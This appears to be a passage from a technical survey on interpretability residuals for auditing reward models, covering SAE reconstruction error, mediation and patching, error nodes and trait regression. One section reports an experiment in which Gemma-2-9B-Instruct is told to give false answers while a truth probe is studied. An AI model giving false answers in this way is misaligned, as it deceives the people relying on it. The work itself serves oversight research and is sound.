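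These differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE trained only on the linear error still missed more than half of it. This is evidence against the idea that the linear error consists mainly of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture, although a less sparse SAE might have done better.

The nonlinear error also harms the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately, the model recovered some of the accuracy it had lost in predicting the next word, roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

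They then tried to shrink the nonlinear error with gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary fixed but searches for the best feature strengths for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. This counts against the view that the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, because better feature strengths should remove some of the SAE's mistakes. The view could still be right if most of the mistakes are in the learned directions, which gradient pursuit does not change. Some of the nonlinear error may also have come from earlier in the network, since SAEs on the preceding attention and MLP blocks predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of it.

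### Wider dictionaries

Training a wider SAE should reduce reconstruction error, because a larger dictionary should miss fewer features. Researchers at OpenAI found that error falls with width along a power law plus a constant, and the constant would remain however wide the dictionary became. Engels and colleagues started from this result.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear error took up roughly the same share of the activation's variance in SAEs of very different widths, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. For example, if a narrow SAE leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained and $B$ predicts half of that, the nonlinear error is 15 per cent of the variance. If a wider SAE leaves 20 per cent unexplained and $B$ predicts a quarter of that, the nonlinear error is still 15 per cent, and only the linear error has fallen, from 15 per cent to 5 per cent.

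The pattern also held for individual tokens. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. If the same is true of reward models, an auditor could use a small SAE to find the answers that are hard to reconstruct, but a larger one would probably reconstruct them badly too.

It is uncertain how far this extrapolates. Outside the middle layers, the nonlinear error did shrink somewhat as dictionaries widened, though few SAEs were available for comparison. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the origin of OpenAI's constant is unresolved. One proposed explanation is that some activations lie along curves, which a dictionary can only approximate with many short straight pieces. The survey notes that curvature increases the number of features needed for a given accuracy but does not by itself imply an error floor. A constant fitted to existing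 SAEs therefore describes the error at the widths people have tried and does not prove that some of it is irreducible.

Sparsity matters as well as width. Letting more features be active at once reduced the nonlinear error in Gemma, but it can also lead an SAE to learn the wrong features, so a smaller error doesn't guarantee a better list of channels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial data generated from 128 known features, in which an SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them with 20 features active at once, but only 23.4 per cent with 50.

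### What the best possible dictionary leaves out

Even a perfectly trained dictionary omits some things, because its objective penalises feature strengths as well as error. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out which concepts can remain in the error. The theory covers dictionaries that minimise the average squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, with non-negative strengths and feature directions of length 1.

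Take a concept that is missing from the dictionary. Let $u$ be its direction, $s$ its strength on a given token, measured from its average, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that strength. If the dictionary is optimal, every feature direction $d_i$ must satisfy

$$\lambda\,\frac{s_{\min}}{\sigma^2} \;\le\; -\,d_i \cdot u \;\le\; \lambda\,\frac{s_{\max}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest strengths that the concept reaches while feature $i$ is off. If the condition fails, a small change to feature $i$ that absorbs part of the concept would reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

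Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the concept's strength is equally often 1 and −1, whether or not the feature is on. The variance is 1, so the concept can stay in the error only if its cosine with every feature is between −0.1 and 0.1. If the strength is 0.2 or −0.2 instead, the variance is 0.04 and the permitted range widens to −0.5 to 0.5. Weak concepts are therefore easier to leave out. The condition doesn't depend on how later layers use the concept, so in a reward model, a weak signal with a large weight in the reward head would be as easy to omit as one with zero weight.

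Dependent concepts behave differently. In Dorrell's example, a dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors. Whenever the dog feature is off, there is no labrador, so $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ coincide and the condition permits only one exact angle. In practice, an optimal dictionary mixes the labrador direction into the dog feature, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Similarly, the extra reward that a reward model gives for citing medical journals might end up in a general citation feature. The analyst would then find a smaller residual and a misleading channel.

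Making the dictionary wider does not eliminate the error. Dorrell shows that once no token has an error longer than $\lambda$, adding a feature cannot reduce the objective, because the penalty would rise by more than the reconstruction error would fall. These results apply to ideal dictionaries, however, and the conditions are necessary rather than sufficient. A real SAE computes its feature strengths with a simple encoder, which adds further error.

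The penalty also treats concentrated and diffuse content differently. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse activations of the form

$$h = a\,v + b\,g$$

Here $v$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait" in a passage of reasoning. The vector $g$ stands for everything else that varies between such passages. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $n$ other directions, all perpendicular to $v$ and to one another. The dictionary contains every one of these directions exactly, so any loss comes from the penalty, which here is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. The theorem bounds how much of the diffuse part survives:

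$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $\hat g$ is the sparse code's version of $b\,g$ and $u$ is now a number rather than a direction.

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $a = b = 1$, the penalty takes 0.1 off every strength and sets anything smaller than 0.1 to zero, so the cue keeps 0.9 of its strength. If the diffuse part covers 100 directions, a typical strength is 0.1, and at most 48 per cent of the diffuse part's squared length survives. If it covers 900 directions, a typical strength is 0.033, and less than 0.3 per cent survives, even though the diffuse part as a whole is as large as the cue.

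Suppose $h$ is the final activation of a reward model whose head gives a weight of 1 to the cue and to each of the 900 directions. The cue adds one point to the score when it is present. The diffuse part shifts the score by about one point in either direction, and nearly all of that shift is in the residual. A preference for careful explanation could plausibly work this way, through hundreds of slight differences in wording and order. It would appear in the error even if nobody had concealed it and the reward model had been under no pressure to hide it.

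Ma and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their experiments. It describes an idealised code rather than SAE training, but the experiments fit it. Across 22 combinations of language model, layer and dataset, they selected features that responded much more to reasoning than to other text. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning was enough to activate 45 to 90 per cent of these features.

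The theorem also makes linear error harder to interpret. When the penalty removes the diffuse part, the missing part is close to $b\,g$, which is a linear function of the activation, so the matrix $B$ would predict it well. A high score on that test can therefore mean either that a wider dictionary would find new features or that the missing content is too spread out for any sparse dictionary to capture.

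### Text far from the training data

A dictionary also leaves out features that its training text rarely contained. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models. On Engels and colleagues' tests, the medical SAEs left less linear error, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear. This fits the view that much of a general SAE's linear error consists of features it has not learned.

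O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Their medical SAEs still left some variance unexplained, even though the researchers had made the task easier by putting all the text into a uniform format. Someone auditing a reward model should still train the SAE on prompts and answers like those in the audit.

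Dorrell's theory offers a way to detect text that is too unfamiliar for an existing SAE. An optimal dictionary must meet conditions on both its features and what it omits. For example, no feature should be active only when another one is. In a GPT-2 SAE trained on ordinary web pages, Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of features and found no violations. English Wikipedia produced none either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did, and the number grew as the text became less like the training data.

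Some features also changed meaning. One that responded to islands and beaches on web pages responded to deeply indented lines in code. In a test of the errors, the clearest problems were among features that responded to blank space in code, which suggests that the dictionary had missed structure there that it could have captured. An analyst who reused the labels from web pages would therefore have some wrong labels as well as a larger residual. The test requires no labelled examples, so it is an easy check to run before applying an existing SAE to a new audit distribution.

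### When explained variance misleads

Delisle and Tan, whose SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the variance while missing 33 per cent of what lay outside the dominant direction, give a simple formula for the gap between the two figures. If that direction, the first principal component, holds a share $p$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1 - p}$$

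At $p = 0.9$, the true figure is ten times the reported one. For the SAE with 99.96 per cent, trained on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the true figure was about 890 times the reported one. The formula matched the measurements to within 0.2 per cent.

On tokens with the very large activations behind the dominant direction, SAEs for several models also used about 63 of their 64 active features to reconstruct that direction. Many different sets of features can do this equally well, so each training run learns a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of a GPT-2 SAE by how much deleting each one worsened the language model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Anyone who ranks a reward model's features this way could also end up naming features that are accidents of training.

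The SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied were among the least affected. In the published Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was only about 2 to 5 per cent larger than the reported share. In a newer set of Qwen dictionaries, it was typically almost 100 times larger, but removing the most extreme activations, less than 1 per cent of the total, brought it down to nearly the reported value.

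The last layer may also be less prone to this distortion than the middle ones. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction held 93 to 94 per cent of the variance in an early and a middle layer but only 11 per cent in the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token of the text reduced the direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent. A reward head reads the last token, so a reward model built on Llama might not be affected. One built on Qwen-2.5-7B still might be, because the share remained at 99.7 per cent without the first token.

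High explained variance can also be the wrong aim. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *ReSAE* that much of an activation is a copy of what earlier layers produced. They choose several layers of a language model and fit a linear map (with a constant) from each chosen layer to the next. They train each later SAE only on what the map does not predict, then add its output to the map's prediction to get the full reconstruction.

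On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE explained 78.0 to 86.4 per cent of the variance, compared with 82.3 to 90.2 per cent for ordinary SAEs, but it preserved the model's predictions better. When the researchers replaced all four layers with reconstructions computed from clean activations, ReSAE gave the lower prediction loss at every level of sparsity. Its lowest loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. When they let the errors of each replacement carry forward to the next in the larger Gemma-2-9B, the loss rose by 0.743 to 1.093 with ReSAE and by 1.591 to 2.371 with ordinary SAEs.

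However, ordinary SAEs did better in Pythia when errors carried forward and few features could be active. They were also usually better at removing a spurious association without damaging useful information. Poduval and colleagues did not test reward models, but their results show that the SAE with the larger error can be more faithful.

### Whether the errors do special harm

Wes Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in the small version of GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-word probabilities between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much as the random points did. If SAE errors were ordinary inaccuracies, the two should have had about the same effect, so the SAEs seemed to be losing exactly what the model needed.

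Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the model responds mainly to the directions in which they vary most. A random step therefore goes mostly in directions that barely affect the output. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, or between two real activations from other texts, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. These steps changed the output about as much as the SAE's error did.

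Engels and colleagues cite this reply as making the effect disappear. Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious. They found a close match at layer 6, but the comparison varied considerably between layers, and they leave that unexplained. The errors can still do a lot of damage, since an SAE's error does roughly as much as a typical step in the directions the model uses. A similar baseline would help with reward models, where a one-point shift after reconstruction is hard to interpret without knowing how far a realistic random step of the same length would have moved the score.

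Real activations also have structure that a list of features does not capture. Each real activation sits on a plateau, a region in which small changes barely affect the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by combining SAE features and found no such plateaus around them, even after matching statistical and geometric properties of the features. A reconstruction might therefore change the model's output partly by moving the activation off its plateau, even if the error contains no information.

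In at least one case the error did contain information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined how Gemma-2 2B chooses a verb to agree with its subject in phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Inserting the error from a prompt with one subject into a prompt with the other moved the model's preference towards the verb that suited the first prompt. A purely disruptive error would not be expected to favour that verb. A commenter suggested repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separately to find out which carried the information, but this had not yet been done.

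## Residuals in tests that intervene on the model

Dividing a score into a sum gives each channel a share, but it does not show what the score would have been without that channel. To find out, a researcher has to intervene on the channel. The mediation residual is the effect that remains when the chosen channels are held fixed. These tests can leave a remainder even when no channel is missing, because the effects of separate changes may not sum to the total effect.

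### Direct and indirect effects of an answer

The definitions come from medical statistics. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) gives the example of a trial in which smokers who quit have fewer heart attacks. Quitting also prevents high blood pressure, so a doctor may want to know how much of the benefit does not come from preventing high blood pressure. Robins and Greenland defined that part in 1992. Pearl renamed it the natural direct effect and added a matching indirect effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001).

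For a reward model, the treatment is switching the answer from $B$ to $A$, and the outcome is the score $r$. Let $Z$ be the chosen channels, such as the strengths of a few features, and let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ be their values when the model processes $A$ and $B$. Then $r(A; Z_B)$ is the score of $A$ after the researcher patches in the channel values from $B$.

| Effect | Pearl's definition | On one preference pair |
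|---|---|---|
| Total | $E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$ | $r(A) - r(B)$ |
| Natural direct | $E[Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$ | $r(A; Z_B) - r(B)$ |
| Natural indirect | $E[Y_{x^*,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$ | $r(B; Z_A) - r(B)$ |
| Controlled direct | $E[Y_{xz}] - E[Y_{x^*z}]$ | $r(A; z) - r(B; z)$ |

In Pearl's notation, $x$ is treatment, $x^*$ is no treatment, and $E$ is an average over people, which corresponds here to an average over pairs of answers. The controlled direct effect holds the channels at one value $z$ for both answers, and deleting a feature from both answers is the case $z = 0$. The mediation residual is the natural direct effect.

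In the Great Wall example, the wrong answer $A$ scored 3.4 and the correct answer $B$ scored 1.9, so the total effect is 1.5. Suppose the only channel is a feature for agreement with the user. If patching the feature's value from $B$ into $A$ lowers $A$'s score to 2.5, the mediation residual is $2.5 - 1.9 = 0.6$. If patching its value from $A$ into $B$ raises $B$'s score to 3.0, the natural indirect effect is $3.0 - 1.9 = 1.1$. The residual and the indirect effect sum to 1.7, which is more than the total effect.

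Pearl shows that the two natural effects add up to the total in linear models. In other models they may not. Robins and Greenland had a different indirect effect, which does add up in every model:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \underbrace{\big[r(A; Z_B) - r(B)\big]}_{\text{natural direct effect}} + \underbrace{\big[r(A) - r(A; Z_B)\big]}_{\text{total indirect effect}}$$

Here that gives 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The analyst could just as well have used the other patch, which explains 1.1 and leaves 0.4. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls an effect "pure" if the other variable stays at its untreated value and "total" if it takes its treated value. Interpretability researchers call patching values from the worse answer into the better one noising, and the reverse denoising. Noising measures the total indirect effect and denoising measures the pure one, so two careful researchers studying the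 same channel and the same pair of answers can report different residuals.

The difference can be as large as the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment. It has no natural indirect effect either, because aspirin alone does nothing. Yet the total effect is a full recovery. The same happens with the reward model that gives a point only for length and agreement together, if $A$ has both and $B$ has neither. With agreement as the channel, denoising would explain none of the point and noising would explain all of it.

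Medical researchers have to estimate natural effects under assumptions that no experiment can check, because they cannot observe a treated patient with the aspirin intake that the same patient would have had untreated. A researcher studying a reward model can run it on the same answer repeatedly, with any channel values, so the effects in the table are simple to compute.

### Two features with nothing missing

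Suppose a reward model responds to only two features. It scores an answer 0 if it has neither feature, 1 if it has only one and 4 if it has both. Answer $A$ has both features and answer $B$ has neither, so the gap to explain is 4.

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Explained | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each feature alone to $B$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove each feature alone from $A$ | 3 | 3 | 6 | −2 |
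| Shapley average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, the score is $f_1 + f_2 + 2f_1f_2$. The last term is an interaction that adds two points when both features are present. Summing the effects of adding each feature alone omits this term, while summing the effects of removing each one alone counts it twice. An analyst who saw only the first row might look for a third feature that does not exist.

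The third row uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. The analyst adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when its turn comes. A feature contributes 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 2. With $n$ channels, the share of channel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

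where $S$ runs over the sets of channels that exclude $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the channels in $S$ have their values from $A$ and the rest have their values from $B$.

Shapley shares always add up to the effect of patching all the chosen features at once, so their zero residual is not evidence that the list of features is complete. The evidence comes from how much of the score gap the joint patch closes. Here, patching both features into $B$ raises its score from 0 to 4, the score of $A$, so they account for the whole gap. If the joint patch had raised the score only to 3, the Shapley shares would have added up to 3, and some other difference between the answers would have to account for the last point, perhaps by interacting with the two features.

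The exact formula is impractical to compute for long lists, since 64 channels have about 18 quintillion subsets. Researchers can average over a sample of random orders instead, but each order needs one run of the model per channel. Nadaf reports that *reward-lens* takes about 30 minutes for 64 patches. At that speed, 100 random orders would take roughly 50 hours for a single pair of answers.

Medical researchers often report the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the second row of the table, each feature mediates 75 per cent of the effect, so the two proportions add up to 150 per cent. A single channel can exceed 100 per cent if another has the opposite effect. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that was suspected of causing blood clots directly, while preventing some by preventing pregnancies. If the direct effect were 3 and the indirect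 effect −1, the direct effect would be 150 per cent of the total. The first division of the Great Wall gap had the same pattern, with correctness contributing −1.2 and everything else 2.7 to a total of 1.5. A proportion above one can therefore be correct, and "per cent of the reward explained" can mislead.

The rules agree when the channels do not interact. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* gives Robins and Greenland's version of this condition, which is that changing the treatment must have the same effect at every level of the mediator. SAE features at the last layer of a reward model meet this condition if the analyst holds the normalisation fixed, but features at earlier layers may not.

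One alternative is to report the interaction separately. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* uses a four-way split into a controlled direct effect, a pure indirect effect and two interaction terms. In the example, with feature 1 as the mediator and zero as its reference level, the direct effect is 1, the indirect effect is 1, the interaction that runs through the mediator is 2 and the other interaction is 0. These four terms are more informative than a residual of 2 or −2, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of channels.

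Some proposals for reward models leave out interaction terms. In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, a position paper without experiments, Liu (2025) writes the score as a weighted sum of circuit activations plus a residual $\epsilon(x)$, and suggests patching to confirm that each circuit affects the score. If two circuits interacted, $\epsilon(x)$ would include the effect of their interaction, along with the contribution of any circuit that the analyst had not found.

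### Backup routes and compensation

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose a reward model gives one point if an answer contains an apology, and two features detect apologies, either of which is enough for the point. Adding each feature alone raises the score by one point, so the separate effects sum to two points when the model gave only one. Removing each alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the point. A researcher who only removed features one at a time would conclude that neither mattered and that the point came from somewhere else. Removing both together would correct this, but the researcher would need to suspect already that they were a pair.

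Compensation produces a similar result by a different mechanism, in which a later component changes its output in response to the intervention. If a component adds 2 points to the score, and a later one adds 1.5 more than usual when the first is missing, deleting the first lowers the score by only 0.5. Both figures are correct, because 2 is the component's contribution to the original sum and 0.5 is the effect of deleting it.

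The researcher can recover the 2 by deleting the component while holding every later component at its original output. This measures the component's direct effect on the score, as attribution by component does. Ordinary patching lets later components respond, so it measures the total effect. The two effects need not be equal, or even rank components in the same order.

### Attribution against patching in two reward models

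Nadaf compared attribution with patching on Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, and found that attribution did not predict the effects of patching. Each model has 32 layers, and so 64 attention and MLP blocks in total. Attribution splits the score exactly among these blocks. On Skywork, the last three MLPs dominated this split. The final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

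Nadaf then took one pair from each of these three categories and noised all 64 blocks, one at a time. A rank correlation of 1 between the two measures means they put the blocks in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLPs in layers 31, 30 and 29 made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91). The largest patching effects came from the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 (30.31 and 11.53) and the attention block in layer 0 (6.09). Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect.

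The average gap for Skywork's helpfulness pairs was only 6.4, so an effect of 30.31 cannot be a share of the preference in the ordinary sense. Layer 0 processes individual words, so replacing its MLP output with that from another answer gives the later layers a mixture of two texts that never occurs in normal use. This is probably why the score collapses. *reward-lens* checks for such cases by measuring how far the patched activation lies from the normal range and flagging patches that combine a large distance with a large effect. Without such a check, a patching effect may reflect damage to the model rather than the channel's usual role.

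Nadaf attributes the small effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, since parallel routes can make up for a missing block. That may be right for layers 29 and 30, but not for the MLP in layer 31. Only the normalisation and the reward head come after it, so no later block can compensate. Replacing its output should change the score, before normalisation, by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. A large contribution with no patching effect therefore suggests that the block contributed about the same to both answers. The normalisation could also have offset the change. Or, if the answers had different lengths and the software aligned them from the first token, the patch could have missed the last token, which is the only one the head uses.

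The comparison also covers only three pairs per model, and Nadaf warns against treating the individual correlations as more than point estimates. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 but the rank correlation was +0.125, because a few extreme blocks had a large influence. By default, *reward-lens* also replaces ArmoRM's 19 objectives, whose weights depend on the prompt, with one average direction, so the contributions do not add up to the score that ArmoRM returns. The results are good evidence that attribution can fail to predict patching, but weak evidence of how often it fails.

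Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests when the two measures agree. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement and verbosity, and added each to Skywork's activations. The score rose almost linearly with the amount added. The slope was 1.002 for agreement, whose direction had a cosine of 0.340 with the reward head's weights, and 0.711 for hedging, whose direction had a cosine of 0.245. For all six concepts the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, so attribution predicted the effect of this intervention almost perfectly. One would expect this if little computation separated the added direction from the reward head.

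### Error nodes

When the channels are SAE features, researchers also have to decide what to do with the reconstruction error during an intervention. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treated the error as a separate channel. They studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They trained SAEs on every attention block, every MLP and the running activation after every layer, and built a graph whose nodes were the features and the error vectors. They estimated the effect of patching each node between two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and kept the nodes with large effects as a circuit.

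To measure how much a circuit $C$ explains, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb with only the circuit working normally, $m(M)$ is the full model's preference, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every node is at its average. One minus the faithfulness is the unexplained share. Fewer than 100 nodes typically reproduced most of the preference, whereas a circuit made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to reproduce half of it. On harder sentences with a relative clause, a circuit of 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

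The features were necessary but not sufficient. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes in the residual stream, the features could no longer come near the full model's performance. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP blocks did less damage. When they kept every error node and removed just a few features, the model lost its preference for the correct verb.

An error node is a whole vector, and setting one to its average may disrupt everything downstream, so this result doesn't show that the errors contained information about singular and plural. The layer 0 patches have the same ambiguity. Marks and colleagues also noticed that better SAEs left a smaller share of the effect to the error nodes, and suggested using that share to measure an SAE's quality.

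In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder, a network that uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output, to replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. The largest version produced the same next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they added back the error at each layer and token as error nodes, and froze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. Every activation and output then matched the original exactly.

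The two models match exactly because error terms make up the difference between them, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that they may still work by different mechanisms. Their graphs show how an error affects later features and the output, but no arrow leads into an error node, so a reader cannot trace the error back to anything in the prompt. If most of a reward model's score came from error nodes, such a graph would account for the whole score but explain very little of it. To check the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues changed the features and compared the model's response with the graph's prediction. The public tool *circuit-tracer* also computes the direct effects of features, error nodes and input tokens, and lets the user set features to new values and observe the output.

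### Freezing the error

An error term that makes the account exact before an intervention can make it wrong afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) demonstrated this with SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, 16 out of 32,768 on Pythia-70M, and set the rest to zero. Removing one feature at layer 3 changes the strengths of the features at layer 4, and often changes which ones are in the top 16. Across five pairs of public SAEs, the selection changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases.

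An ordinary attribution graph holds the set of selected features fixed. Li's alternative predicts the new strengths of all the features and then selects the top 16 again. For the SAEs on layers 3 and 4, this reduced the median error in the predicted strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

Li then wrote the predicted strengths back into the model, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb. Over 4,893 interventions, the more accurate strengths gave worse predictions than the ordinary graph, with an average error of 0.285 compared with 0.146. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.237.

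For example, suppose an SAE has two perpendicular features but can keep only the stronger one, and the activation is $(1.0, 0.9)$. The reconstruction is $(1.0, 0)$ and the error is $(0, 0.9)$. An intervention at an earlier layer moves the activation slightly, to $(0.9, 1.0)$. The second feature is now stronger, so the reconstruction becomes $(0, 1.0)$ and the error $(0.9, 0)$. With a reward head of $(1, 2)$, the true score rises from 2.8 to 2.9. But if the researcher combines the new reconstruction with the old error, the activation becomes $(0, 1.9)$ and the score 3.8. The predicted change is ten times too large, even though the predicted features are exactly right. If the researcher instead kept the first feature selected, the activation would be $(0.9, 0.9)$ and the score 2.7, which is much closer to the true score, although the predicted change has the wrong sign.

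In the real SAEs, the features that entered or left the selection contributed a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation. The change in the error cancelled the excess, but freezing the error prevented this. In a pair of SAEs without a fixed number of active features, the figure was 0.045, so the problem depends heavily on the type of SAE. Li tested the effect on the model's output with one task and one pair of layers in a small language model, but the toy example applies to any model with an SAE that fixes the number of active features, including a reward model.

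Keeping the error is still correct at the layer where the researcher intervenes, because subtracting a feature there leaves the rest of the activation, including the error, as it was. Keeping the old error at a later layer is a mistake, because the intervention has already changed the error there. Letting the model compute the later layers as usual avoids this. Li also found that predictions across two layers should not pass through SAE features in the middle. Predictions that did so had errors of 0.884 and 0.999 in the predicted strengths, compared with 0.053 for a prediction that used the full activation until the end.

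### Features that a readout uses and features that drive behaviour

A probe, like a reward head, is a linear readout from an activation. It is a classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations to detect something, such as whether a statement is true. The formula that divides a reward into SAE feature contributions also works for a probe's output, but a probe is not part of the language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that matter most to a probe's output also affect the model's behaviour.

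Researchers told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers to true-or-false questions, and used a probe for truth at layer 20. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is well above the 0.6 expected by chance.

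When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked highly on both lists, the model's answer reversed in 13 per cent of cases. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe reversed it in 6 per cent, and removing 16 random features reversed it in 1 per cent. The probe's own output, by contrast, shifted more when they removed the probe-only features (24 per cent) than the shared ones (5 per cent). When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap in reversed answers was narrower, at 12.2 per cent for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only ones.

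Removing the probe's entire direction from the activation reversed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the probe was relevant to the model's behaviour. The problem was ranking features by their alignment with the probe, which ignores how strongly each feature responds to the text. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, which takes the strength of the response into account. Removing these features reversed 17.6 per cent of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. Only three of them were among the 16 most closely aligned with the probe.

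Removing more features did not always have a larger effect. The share of reversed answers rose to 31 per cent when 96 shared features were removed but fell to 10 per cent when all 126 were, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. An analyst who tested only the full set would have underestimated the effect of the top-ranked features. In one test, 86 of 90 reversals went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the reversals did not make the model more honest.

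The study covers one language model, one layer and one task. In a reward model, the features that the head reads do affect the score, because the head produces it. But ranking features by $w \cdot d_i$ alone can still mislead, because a feature with a large $w \cdot d_i$ may hardly ever respond to real answers. The analyst has to multiply $w \cdot d_i$ by the feature's response on the audit distribution to judge which features matter. For a policy trained on the reward model, the probe is the closer comparison, because the reward head is not part of the policy. The features that explain why an answer scored well need not be the ones that led the policy to write it.

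## Explaining scores with named traits and searching what remains

An analyst who cannot see inside a reward model can still regress its scores on named traits, with a language model as the judge that rates each answer:

$$r(x,y) \approx c + \sum_j \beta_j\, t_j(x,y)$$

where $t_j$ is the answer's rating on trait $j$, from 0 to 1, $\beta_j$ is the trait's weight and $c$ is a constant. Each residual belongs to an answer that someone can read, so the answers that the fit predicts worst are a natural place to look for missing traits.

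Suppose a reward model gives every answer 1 point, adds up to 2 points for length, and adds 3 for agreeing with the user. The analyst's model of the score includes only length. One answer in ten agrees with the user, and agreement is unrelated to length. The best fit raises the constant to 1.3, which leaves a residual of 2.7 for each agreeing answer and −0.3 for each of the others. If the analyst reads 25 answers out of 100, a random sample will include two or three agreeing answers on average, while the 25 with the largest squared residuals will include all ten.

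### How Obj-Disco builds its list

Chen and colleagues automated this search in a method called Obj-Disco. It needs the reward model's scores and four or five checkpoints of a policy saved during training. The squared residual of one answer is

$$\mathcal{E}(x,y) = \Big(R^*(x,y) - \mathcal{C}\big(t_1(x,y),\dots,t_n(x,y)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $R^*$ is the real reward and $\mathcal{C}$ is the fitted function, usually a linear regression with no negative weights. A penalty for length therefore has to appear on the list as a reward for brevity. The method averages $\mathcal{E}$ over answers and checkpoints and takes the square root, which gives a figure called Obj-Error.

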